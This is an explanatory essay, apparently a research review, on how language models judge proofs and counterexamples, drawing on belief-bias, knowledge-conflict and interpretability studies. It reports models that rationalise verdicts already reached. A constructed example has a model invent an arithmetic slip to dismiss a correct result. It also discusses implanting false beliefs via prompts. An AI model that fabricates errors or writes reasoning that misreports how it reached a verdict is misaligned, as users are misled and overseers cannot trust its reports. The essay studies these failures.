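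Feng and colleagues ran into the same problem with their agent's built-in verifier, since most of the answers it passed turned out to be flawed. So an answer can pass a system's own verifier and still be more likely wrong than right. The verifier's error rate can't be calculated from this result, because nobody graded the answers it rejected.

### Why a calculation can overturn the prior at once

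A certificate changes the probabilities because a false one is very unlikely to pass a check by accident. To accept the misprinted version of Lander and Parkin's equation, a careless checker would have to make an arithmetic error that exactly offset the misprint.

Suppose the chance of such a slip is one in a billion, and a careless checker adds up a correct equation properly only 60% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds by 0.6 divided by one billionth, which is 600 million. A claim that began at one in a million now has odds of 600 to 1 in its favor. One pass by this careless checker raises the odds more than four passes by the careful reader in the table.

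A failed match is much weaker evidence than a successful one. This checker fails on 40% of correct equations and nearly all incorrect ones, so a failure only cuts the odds that an equation is correct to about 40% of what they were. After a mismatch, it makes sense to redo the sum. The same asymmetry applies to Alpöge's map. An algebra slip can easily make a constant determinant look variable, but it is very unlikely to make every unwanted term in a variable determinant cancel.

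This reasoning works only if the checker does the calculation. If a model copies the expected −2 from the prompt, the chance of a false match is far higher than one in a billion. Exact computation in separate software removes that risk and most arithmetic errors, leaving problems such as a mistyped formula. A match obtained this way is strong enough to outweigh a prior of one in a million.

### "The conclusion is false, so the proof has an error somewhere"

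A judge can reject an argument without finding anything wrong with it. Philosophers call this kind of response Moorean, after G. E. Moore, who answered skeptical arguments by saying that he was more certain of having hands than of the skeptic's premises. Applied to a proof, it runs:

1. If every step of the proof is correct, its conclusion is true.
2. The conclusion is false.
3. Therefore, at least one step is incorrect.

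The logic is valid, so everything depends on how well the judge knows the second premise. An equation that appeared in an episode of *The Simpsons* shows the reply working as it should:

$$1782^{12} + 1841^{12} = 1922^{12}$$

On a calculator with a ten-digit display, the two sides of the equation agree. But Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, says that no two twelfth powers of positive whole numbers add up to another twelfth power. Anyone who knows the theorem can conclude that the equation is false and that the calculator has rounded. Aaronson describes using the same method. After spending four months proving a lower bound on the time quantum computers need to solve a certain problem, he could reject papers without reading them if they violated the bound.

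The reply is weaker when the second premise is only a belief. Aaronson links to an argument that if the approach in the network preprint were sound, P would equal NP. Most researchers expect P and NP to differ, so this was a good reason to suspect an error. But nobody has proved that they differ, and a correct proof using that approach would have been a major discovery.

The reply fails altogether when the second premise is only that the problem is open. "Nobody has refuted this conjecture" means only that nobody had done so by some date, not that the conjecture is true. A correct counterexample would make that sentence out of date. A model that infers a typo because the problem is called open is dismissing a counterexample on the grounds that nobody had found one before.

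Even a sound Moorean reply doesn't locate the error. It establishes only that some step fails, whether on page 2 or page 40. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that the *Simpsons* equation is false, but a parity check shows what is wrong with it. Since 1782 and 1922 are even and 1841 is odd, the left side is odd and the right side is even.

A judge who has only the Moorean reply can honestly say, "I expect an error but have not found one." Claiming that a particular step is false needs separate support. If the judge picks a step because some step has to be wrong, the user gets an invented error and may waste days trying to fix a correct step.

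Checking also narrows down where an error could be, because each step the judge verifies shifts suspicion onto the remaining steps. Once a judge has confirmed the determinant and the three points of Alpöge's map, either the confirmation went wrong or the conjecture is false.

### Open, believed and proved

When a claimed counterexample contradicts a proved theorem, either the counterexample or the published proof is wrong. Usually it's the counterexample, but published proofs do fail, as the incorrect proofs of the Jacobian conjecture show. Gwern, in *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks*, stresses that proofs are empirically unreliable. The weight a theorem deserves therefore depends on how many people have checked it, used it or proved it in another way. An open conjecture has no accepted proof, so a counterexample contradicts at most the expectation that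 the conjecture is true.

Mathematicians may expect a conjecture to be true because they have confirmed it in many special cases, failed to find a counterexample, or noticed that it would fit well with other results. This is real evidence, but it covers only what people have tried, which for the Jacobian conjecture did not include Alpöge's map. In a 2020 essay on conjectures, *What if they are all wrong?*, the UCLA mathematician Igor Pak argued for putting more effort into disproving them.

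Past results justify some humility about whether an open conjecture is true. Of the Erdős problems that Willems counts as proved or disproved, about 29% were disproved. Erdős posed some of these as questions without predicting the answer, and the rate may differ for the problems that remain. But even a confident expectation can be wrong. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians generally believed the unit distance conjecture until OpenAI's model refuted it.

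The probability that a conjecture is true also differs from the probability that a particular argument about it works. In 2017 Norbert Blum claimed a proof that P and NP differ, as most researchers expect. According to Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man*, Aaronson said he would bet $200,000 against the proof. He could make that bet and still think the conclusion very likely true. The one-in-a-million prior in the Bayesian example is about arguments. A model that applies it to the conjecture itself, and so assigns the conjecture a 99.9999% probability of being true, wrongly treats the poor record of amateur proofs as evidence for the conjecture.

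### How 2026 changed the base rate

The record of failed proofs comes mostly from a time when people wrote the proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on Bloom's website changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month. Monthly figures from Willems add up to 119 in the first nine months of 2026, or about 13 a month. The site listed roughly 700 open problems at the start of 2026, so a model whose training data ended then would have an outdated status for about one in six of them by the end of September.

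Willems's data shows when the database changed but not whether a model helped, so these counts don't measure how many problems AI solved. Some changes came from people noticing old solutions. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list ten problems marked as open for which they located published solutions. Whatever the cause, "open" on this list has become a weaker reason for a judge to doubt a solution.

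How much an "open" label should count against a claimed proof depends on the problem. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. A short solution to a question that few people have tried deserves much less suspicion than a short solution to P versus NP.

How many claimed solutions survive depends heavily on the standard used to judge them. Feng and colleagues judged 63 answers technically correct, but 50 answered a misreading of the question or a badly worded version of it, which left 13. The number that seemed new fell from nine to five as the team found earlier solutions in the literature.

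*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the figure mixes new proofs with old ones and relies on the website's labels. The figure can still serve as a rough prior that an answer from such a system correctly addresses the intended problem. With this prior, an answer that passes the same illustrative 99% check once has a 65% chance of being correct, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the famous problem. A model that applies the famous problem's prior to these answers will reject many correct ones.

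Claims that people have already reviewed hold up much better. In Willems' data, six problems lost their resolved status in late 2025, and none did in the first nine months of 2026. Claims straight from an author are harder to assess. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) covers mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 whose authors disclosed substantive use of AI. It includes 510 records of named open problems described as fully resolved, 329 as true and 181 as false. A language model extracted these labels from the authors' descriptions, and nobody checked the mathematics.

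AI has also made wrong proofs easier to produce. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people increasingly post papers of 100 to 200 pages that a model has written and checked and no human has read. If wrong claims increase faster than correct ones, the prior probability that an unreviewed proof is correct should fall, even as models solve more problems.

OpenAI's October 2026 release shows how hard it is to settle on a number. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports 372 claimed solutions from about 4,000 problems attempted, of which 127 came with machine-checkable code. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, counts 722 manuscripts behind those claims and three withdrawals, all from work without formal proofs. Experts had barely begun reading the manuscripts, so three withdrawals out of 722 does not establish a low error rate.

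Any base rate that a model learns in training can now go out of date within weeks. In September 2026 Adamczewski and Bloom reported that one of five models had solved two of their 68 selected Erdős problems, at up to $300 per attempt, and the other four had solved none. The following month, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's release solved many of the 68.

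## Judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable

A person or model can have a strong prior about a conclusion and still assess the argument for it fairly if they keep the two separate, but people find this hard. Psychologists have studied the problem since the 1920s, often with syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises are meant to establish a conclusion. An experimenter can change a syllogism's subject matter without changing its logic, then check whether the verdict changes. Researchers now run the same kind of experiment on language models.

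### Validity and believability

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The premises themselves may be false. A conclusion is believable if it fits what people already think about the world. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, built all four combinations of the two properties from the same few words. One of their sets, lightly reworded, runs:

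| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

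The valid argument on the right and the invalid one on the left have the same premises. If no addictive things are cheap, then the cheap cigarettes can't be addictive, so the strange conclusion follows. The sensible conclusion doesn't follow, because both premises would also be true in a world where the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes and the cheap cigarettes are harmless. Every addictive thing in that world is a cigarette, so the sensible conclusion is false there.

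### How often people accept each kind

Evans and his coauthors gave these problems to students at Plymouth Polytechnic. In the first experiment, the premises were embedded in short passages written like newspaper articles. Students were told to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers in each of three experiments.

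| | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

In the first experiment, the students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the argument was valid, and validity affected their answers only when the conclusion was unbelievable. The second experiment gave one group the premises without a passage, which made no significant difference. The third put more stress on logical necessity, but a large bias remained. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, later found that people were also slower when validity and believability conflicted.

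In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations for why logic matters more when the conclusion is unbelievable. The first is selective scrutiny, in which people look at the conclusion first and examine the logic only if they disbelieve it. The second is that people misunderstand logical necessity. The premises about cigarettes don't contradict the believable conclusion, so a student may feel free to accept it. Evans and colleagues mention a third possibility, that their unbelievable conclusions weren't very unbelievable. On a seven-point scale, people rated them only about one point below the middle, while they rated the believable ones near the top.

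Selective scrutiny would explain why some models checked Alpöge's map far more often than they needed to. It also suggests that the greater danger is accepting a flawed proof of a familiar theorem, since a judge that examines only what it disbelieves will check a surprising counterexample carefully but not a proof whose conclusion it already believes.

In the second experiment, 48 students also explained their answers aloud. Of these, 29 accepted the valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of the 29 mentioned both premises. Only one of the 19 who rejected it mentioned both. Evans and colleagues thought that some explanations were rationalizations of decisions already made, so the explanations may not show which students had reasoned from the premises. A model's written reasoning may also be a rationalization of an answer it had already reached.

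### The effect in early language models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new syllogisms for *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) so that models could not have seen them in training. A later version of the paper compares people with five models: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The researchers measured how likely each model was to continue the prompt with each possible answer, so the models could not reason in writing first.

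All five models did better when the believability of the conclusion pointed to the right answer. Their main bias, as in people, was to call an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 relied more on content than on logic. The larger PaLM 2 was more accurate overall, but more accurate models were not always less biased. These results date from the beginning of this research, and the models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

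### Fourteen newer models

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms. They started with 40 and made three variants of each by replacing the key terms with invented words, swapping the premises, or both. They ran each model with four prompt styles and three randomness settings.

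The study measures bias as a model's accuracy when logic and belief agree minus its accuracy when they conflict. This difference was positive for 12 of the 14 models and averaged 10.8 percentage points. The average probably overstates the effect of belief, because the study counts conclusions about invented things such as "blargs" as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 "agreement" items are invalid arguments, while 58 of the 78 "conflict" items are valid ones. A model that answered "incorrect" every time, regardless of the argument, would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, which would register as a bias of 52 points.

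The last column below estimates how much of each model's bias comes from a general tendency to answer "correct" or "incorrect". The estimate is based on the paper's published totals but does not appear in the paper. It is the bias a model would show if it accepted valid and invalid arguments at its actual overall rates, regardless of whether their conclusions were believable.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Valid arguments accepted (%) | Reported bias (points) | Bias expected if belief had no effect |
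|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 59.2 | 16.2 | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 69.8 | 46.7 | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7 | 42.8 | +28.0 | +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9 | 86.5 | +12.5 | +2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8 | 91.6 | +7.9 | +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3 | 98.6 | +1.4 | +1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4 | 93.1 | −13.7 | −25 |

Qwen3-Next Thinking's tendency to reject arguments accounts for all of the strong bias it appears to show in the paper. Gemma appears biased in the opposite direction because it accepts more than half of the invalid arguments as well as 93% of the valid ones. Correcting for this reveals about 11 points of ordinary belief bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite still has about 10 points of bias after the correction, and the average across all 14 models falls from 10.8 points to about 4. The correction is rough, since some syllogisms may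 be harder than others for reasons unrelated to belief.

Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B) scored at least 99% and had reported biases below two points. With scores that high, there are hardly any errors that belief could have caused.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval is an annual set of competitions in which research teams work on the same language-processing problems. In Task 11 of the 2026 competition, systems had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of whether they were plausible. The main English subtask had 960 training examples and 191 test items. Its organizers ranked systems by accuracy, with a penalty for the content effect, their term for plausibility influencing judgments of validity.

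The content effect is the average of two gaps in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid ones. Only the first gap measures belief bias. A system that called every argument invalid would have a content effect of 50, even though plausibility played no part in its answers.

Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, took a majority vote among five combinations of model and prompt, using Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B. The vote was right on 95.9% of valid training arguments with believable conclusions and 96.0% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 90.2% and 91.9%, so believability changed accuracy by less than two points in both cases. Most of the reported content effect of 3.39 came from a mild tendency to call arguments valid.

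Chance alone also produces a content effect. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out how large it should be for an unbiased system that has the same accuracy *a* in all four groups, with *N* items in each:

$$E[\text{CE}] \approx 200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}$$

The test set had about 48 items per group, so an unbiased system with 98% accuracy should get a content effect of about 2.3, enough to cut its final score to less than half of a perfect system's. Kartáč and colleagues found that only four submissions' content effects differed significantly from an unbiased system's. They also found mistakes in the training labels. In one example, the premises are that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and the conclusion is that all birds are flightless. The conclusion follows, but the dataset marked the argument invalid. A belief-biased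 judge would have made the same mistake, although nobody has shown that belief caused this one.

Kartáč and colleagues also tested Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small model trained to reason before it answers. When they asked it for a verdict on the first 500 training examples, it was right 84% of the time and had a content effect of 14.67. Their formula gives about 3.7 for an unbiased system with the same accuracy and number of items, so chance is unlikely to explain the result, though some of the effect may again be a general lean toward one answer. They then had the model only translate each sentence into logical notation, and used a theorem prover to reach the verdict. Accuracy rose to 96% and the content effect fell to 2.28.

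Other teams got good results by keeping the subject matter out of the decision. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, reduced each argument to its logical form, looked it up in a table of the 24 valid forms and reported a perfect score. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a model on syllogisms that used abstract placeholders instead of real things, and it reached 96% accuracy.

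So at least one small reasoning model still seems to show the effect, while the strongest models from 2025 barely show it on syllogisms. Newer models probably do at least as well on arguments this short. The difference may depend partly on how a model represents validity and plausibility, since *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) links the size of the effect to how the two are related inside the model.

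### A flawed proof of a true theorem

Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by taking any finite list of primes, multiplying them together and adding 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The result must have a prime factor, and that factor can't be on the list, so no finite list contains every prime.

A common flawed version says that the product of the first n primes plus one is always prime, so each n gives a new prime. This works for the first five cases, which give 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311. The sixth case refutes it:

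$$2\cdot3\cdot5\cdot7\cdot11\cdot13+1 = 30031 = 59\cdot509$$

The theorem is still true, and the proof is easy to repair because neither 59 nor 509 was on the list and Euclid's argument needs only one new prime factor. But the proof as written contains a false step, so a judge asked whether it is correct should reject it.

This is the same kind of case as the invalid argument about addictive things. A judge with belief bias accepts the proof because the theorem is famous and the argument looks like Euclid's, but a judge could also accept it without that bias, by testing only the first five cases, which is too few.

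Even a judge that knows about 30031 can go wrong, because a correct proof can contain nearly the same sentence. Suppose, for contradiction, that the first n primes are the only primes. Then no smaller prime divides their product plus one, so that number must itself be prime, which contradicts the assumption that the list was complete. Here the step follows from an assumption that the proof later rejects. A judge that rejects every proof containing the sentence has recognized a well-known error but hasn't checked whether each proof makes it.

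Changing the conclusion of a flawed proof can show whether a judge is relying on belief. A flawed proof of Euclid's theorem might claim that one more than the product of the first n primes is always prime. The same false step would prove that infinitely many primes have this form, which is an open problem, and that 30031 is prime, which is false. A judge that checks the step rejects all three proofs for the same reason, while one that goes by the conclusion accepts the proof of Euclid's theorem, rejects the proof that 30031 is prime, and probably rejects the proof of the open problem without being able to say what is wrong with it. The syllogism studies contain no mathematical proofs, so they give reason to expect that models judge proofs by their conclusions but don't show that they do.

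### Why proofs may turn out differently

Belief bias could be worse for proofs than for syllogisms, because a syllogism takes one step to check and a proof can have hundreds, some of them unstated. Lampinen and colleagues also gave their models a much easier task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", and found no significant effect of belief on accuracy. The effect appeared when the logic got harder. A model that judges syllogisms almost perfectly could therefore still rely on belief when a long proof is hard for it to follow.

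Belief is also better evidence about a proof than about a syllogism. "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, so whales walk" is valid, and its conclusion is false only because its first premise is false. If a proof from accepted axioms reaches a false conclusion, one of its steps must be wrong. Rejecting an argument because of its conclusion is therefore always a mistake in Evans's task, but for a proof it can be a sound Moorean reply. Believing the conclusion is not a good reason to accept a proof, though, since a true theorem can have any number of bad proofs.

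An open conjecture doesn't fit neatly into either column of the cigarette table. When mathematicians have no strong expectation either way, the closest match may be the syllogisms with invented words, since a judge has no opinion about those. But Lampinen and colleagues found that the early models GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla strongly tended to call these syllogisms valid regardless of their logic.

Some of the models with the largest reported biases can hardly do the task. In the study by Poddar and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B was right 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Its reported bias of 21 points is therefore very weak evidence of how a model that can follow a proof would judge one.

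## How stored beliefs enter a verdict inside the model

The syllogism experiments show that believability changes some models' verdicts, but they don't show how. A model stores what it learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. When it reads a prompt, it computes numbers called activations, layer by layer, and the last layer's activations determine the next word. A belief about a famous conjecture is stored in the weights and can affect the verdict only by affecting the activations. No study cited here traces this process for a mathematical conjecture, so the evidence below comes from syllogisms, everyday facts, summaries and faulty exam problems.

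### Validity and plausibility as directions

The activations at one layer are a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* looks for directions in this space that correspond to "valid" and "true". Its 1,280 syllogisms use ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. The model judges whether each syllogism is valid and, in a separate task where it is given only the conclusions, whether each conclusion is true in the real world.

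To find the validity direction, the researchers record the activations just before the model gives its answer. They average them over the arguments the model calls valid, do the same for the arguments it calls invalid, and subtract:

$$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}}$$

The researchers compute the plausibility direction the same way, using conclusions the model labels true or false. They group items by the model's own answers rather than the correct ones because they want to know what the model treats as valid or true.

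Researchers can steer the model by adding the validity vector to its activations, which should push it toward "valid", or by subtracting the vector, which should push it toward "invalid". In Qwen2.5-32B, steering against the original answer flipped nearly every verdict in the late layers and almost none in the early layers.

The validity and plausibility directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in the two main models. The cosine similarity between validity and two unrelated concepts, such as whether a request is harmless, was between −0.17 and 0.13. Steering along the plausibility direction in some late layers also flipped many verdicts about validity, and steering along the validity direction flipped verdicts about truth.

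The similarity partly explains the flipped verdicts. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, 60% of the length of one lies along the other, so adding the plausibility vector has some of the same effect as adding the validity vector. The similarity may have little to do with logic. "Valid" and "true" are both the favorable answer to a yes-or-no question, and the researchers took their measurements just as the model was about to answer. A shared direction for "yes" could produce both the similarity and the flipped verdicts. The control concepts don't fully rule this out, because "harmless" is less obviously a way of saying yes than "valid" or "true".

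The correlation with behavior is harder to explain this way. Across 57 measurements on several models and prompts, plausibility affected the verdicts more when the two directions were more similar. The paper measures plausibility's influence by the content effect, which here runs from 0, when plausibility makes no difference to accuracy, to 1, when it fully determines the verdict.

| Content effect | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
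|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 0.348 | 0.213 |
| Reasoning in writing first | 0.096 | 0.014 |
| Answering at once, with a debiasing vector | 0.072 | 0.043 |

Written step-by-step reasoning removed most of the bias, but it didn't make the two directions significantly less similar. The model seems to compensate for their overlap when it reasons this way.

To make the debiasing vector, the researchers subtracted the average activation on the plausibility task from the average on the validity task and multiplied the result by 1.5. Adding the vector at a single layer removed about 80% of the content effect in both models, but they chose a layer and a multiplier that worked well, so the reduction could be smaller on new problems. Accuracy barely changed in Qwen2.5-32B. For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports a rise from 86.5% to 96.7%, but it gives the same 96.7% for that model's written reasoning,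 so one of the figures may be a copying error.

It's unclear how much of this carries over to a conjecture's known status. The plausibility direction comes from sentences that are either true or false, such as "Some dogs are cats", but a conjecture's known status can also be "open". A model might represent an open conjecture as probably true, as doubtful, or in some way unrelated to this direction.

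The paper suggests that the overlap may arise because models rarely see valid arguments with false premises, since most valid arguments in ordinary text start from true ones. This explanation seems to apply to mathematics too, where the imbalance is probably even greater. Most complete proofs in textbooks and journals establish statements that the same text calls theorems, and a model has few chances to see a correct proof of something that other texts call open. It could easily learn to associate correct proofs with settled statements.

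### Facts in the prompt against facts in the weights

When a user tells a model that someone has refuted a conjecture, the prompt contradicts the conjecture's status as stored in the model's weights. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. They usually study it by putting a statement in the prompt that contradicts what the model learned, asking a question whose answer depends on that statement, and checking whether the answer matches the prompt or what the model learned.

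In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small model. One false fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They put this in the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) and, among other things, asked for an itinerary for a visit to Canada's capital. The unmodified model's answers often accepted such facts but almost always mentioned that they came from the prompt. On simple questions about the facts, only 9% of answers used them as the model's own knowledge.

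A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, was easier to persuade but didn't stay persuaded when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each false fact and kept the most effective one. With that prompt, Llama used the false fact when writing code and when estimating quantities several steps removed from it. Its apparent belief dropped substantially when the researchers told it to answer from common sense and first principles, and it often gave up the claim when a second model argued against it for four turns.

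Models tend to rely on a claim in the prompt when a task needs it and nobody questions it, and on what is stored in their weights once somebody does. The content of the claim also matters. Slocum and colleagues found it harder to make models accept claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, than invented details about recent events.

A request to check a proof invites scrutiny, so it is more like the debate than the itinerary, and we might expect the model's stored beliefs to prevail. But a reader can confirm a proof by working through it, while no calculation from the system prompt can establish that New York is in the Himalayas. The experiments are therefore a better guide to cases where a user merely reports that a conjecture has been resolved, as in Cook's exchange with Claude, where the stored belief prevailed.

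The weights can also contain conflicting claims. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models resolved contradictions in their training data by how often each claim appeared or how trustworthy its source looked. Either rule would make a model less likely to accept a solution published shortly before its training cutoff.

A model can respond as if a claim were true while its activations mark it as false. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates middle-layer activations into the words they make more likely. When the unmodified model processed a false fact from the prompt, the lens showed words such as "false" and "wrong" more than it did without the fact. Slocum and colleagues got a more mixed result with probes, simple classifiers trained on activations. An ordinary truth probe mostly classed prompted falsehoods as true, but a stricter one could still separate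 most of them from real knowledge. The studies used different models and measures, so it isn't clear how far they disagree.

### Verdict first, reasons afterwards

A model that writes out its reasoning before stating its verdict may have computed the verdict before it started writing. The reasoning is then a rationalization, which justifies the verdict but did not produce it.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested model judges by having each compare two summaries of a document, one written by a language model and one produced by older software that extracts sentences. They changed the labels on the summaries but not the summaries themselves.

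| Condition | What the judge saw besides the two summaries |
|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing |
| Truth | Labels saying correctly which kind of system produced each summary |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | A credible-looking badge that carried no information |
| Reveal-After | Swapped labels, followed by the correct ones |

False labels and placebo badges led to substantial rationalization by the judges, and a wordier or more confident style changed both their rankings and their reasons even when the summaries were otherwise identical. If the judges had relied only on the summaries, they would have given the same ranking for the same reasons in every condition.

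One measure uses only cases where the judge reached the same verdict with swapped labels as with no labels, and records how much the explanation changed. Since the summaries and the verdict are the same, any change in the explanation comes from the labels or from ordinary variation between runs. Tapwal and colleagues also had the judges write notes on each summary, with quotations, before stating a preference. The judges could not edit the notes afterwards and had to score the summaries from them. This procedure made the judges much less sensitive to the labels.

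A problem's known status, unlike a badge, is some evidence of whether a proof is correct. But it doesn't affect whether line 12 follows from line 11, so a judge should report the same errors whatever it believes about the problem.

An invented algebra error would break this rule. Here is a made-up example using Alpöge's map. A model computes the determinant at the point (1, 1, 0), writes down the correct matrix and expands it along the top row:

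$$13\cdot(-16) - 41\cdot 18 + 8\cdot 118 = -208 - 738 + 944 = -2$$

The model then writes that a constant determinant would refute an open conjecture, so there must be a mistake, and it redoes the arithmetic. This time it replaces the correct factor 118 with 116 in the last product, writes 8 · 116 = 928, gets a total of −18 and concludes that the determinant varies.

It is suspicious that a wrong number replaces a right one after an unexpected total appears. A cruder version would skip the calculation. The response would open with the claim that the determinant can't be constant and later mention "terms that fail to cancel" without listing them.

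One such trace wouldn't prove much, because people and models also make ordinary mistakes when they recheck their work. Verdicts alone, such as the five rejections in Woolf's test, don't help either. It would be more informative to compare how often a model overwrites a correct intermediate result when the prompt names the conjecture and when it gives only the matrix.

There is some evidence that models settle on answers early. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin planted hints in prompts. A probe that read the model's activations before it had written any reasoning predicted its use of the hint as accurately as a second model that read the entire reasoning. Slocum and colleagues found that a model rarely reversed an initial belief once it had stated it in its reasoning. But they tested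 beliefs about matters such as the right temperature for baking a cake, where thinking longer produces no new evidence. A calculation can produce a result that forces a reversal, as it did for the model in Aragon's essay.

### When a model detects a flaw and answers anyway

Xiros and colleagues studied whether models recognize that a mathematical problem has no solution. They started with 313 ordinary exam and competition problems and used 1,102 altered versions that lack necessary information or contain a contradiction. The "solvability" in their title does not refer to open problems, which are usually well posed but not yet solved.

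One altered problem is to count the license plates that have two different letters followed by two different digits, with the added condition that the two letters must be the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170 despite the contradiction, but a probe of its activations classified the problem as unsolvable.

The researchers trained two probes for each model. The "knowledge" probe predicts whether a problem is unsolvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicts whether the model will treat it as unsolvable. A knowledge probe's score is how often it correctly ranks a random pair of problems, one unsolvable and one solvable. Guessing would score 50%. The knowledge probes scored from about 66% to 87% across seven models. The verbalization probes, scored the same way but on how the model treated the problems, ranged from 83% to 94%.

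Hints in the prompt mostly affected the verbalization probe. When the prompt said that the problem was very likely unsolvable, only the verbalization probe's prediction changed on 55% of the unsolvable problems for Gemma 4 31B, and only the knowledge probe's changed on 8%. The gap was smaller in other models but in the same direction.

"Knowledge" may be too strong a word for the first signal. A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the right answer, but the model may not use that information. The steering results support this caution. In Gemma and Llama, steering changed the internal signals but had no measurable effect on the answers. It did make two Qwen models more willing to call flawed problems unsolvable, but at high strength and without a safeguard, it also made the smaller model give up on 60 to 80% of the solvable problems.

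If known status worked in a similar way, a model's activations could reflect a successful check of a proof even when the model writes that the proof fails. This could explain GPT-5.6 Sol's reply about a typographical error, but the model may instead have lacked confidence in its own calculation. We would need to examine its activations to tell which explanation is right.

### How firmly a model holds a belief

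A model may be equally confident of two claims and still give one up more easily. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) illustrates this with a model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". The belief about Oslo is more fragile because the model also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible.

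They measure the stability of a belief P by pairing it with every other statement x that the model doesn't disbelieve:

$$\gamma(P) = \text{the share of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t$$

Here t is the lowest probability at which the model counts as believing a statement. To estimate the probability of P given x, the researchers give the model a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and apply a probe to its activations. A belief scores 1 if its probability stays at or above t for every x.

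Across 12 models, average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, repeated challenges in conversation moved less stable beliefs more, on average, than more stable beliefs with similar probabilities.

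Models can also drop a belief without seeing any argument against it. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) put 100 made-up statements in the prompt, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and then asked whether an unrelated true statement was correct. Models frequently stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Statements from well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, generally had less effect. The models could answer "neither true nor false", which counted as withdrawing the belief, so they may not have come to think that the true statements were false.

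A mathematician's belief that the Jacobian conjecture is open should score high on this measure, because most statements, such as where Oslo is, have no bearing on it. A correct counterexample should still overturn it completely. Because the measure averages over many statements, that one case would hardly affect the score, so a high score can't show whether a correct counterexample would change a model's belief.

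### Beliefs that researchers implant

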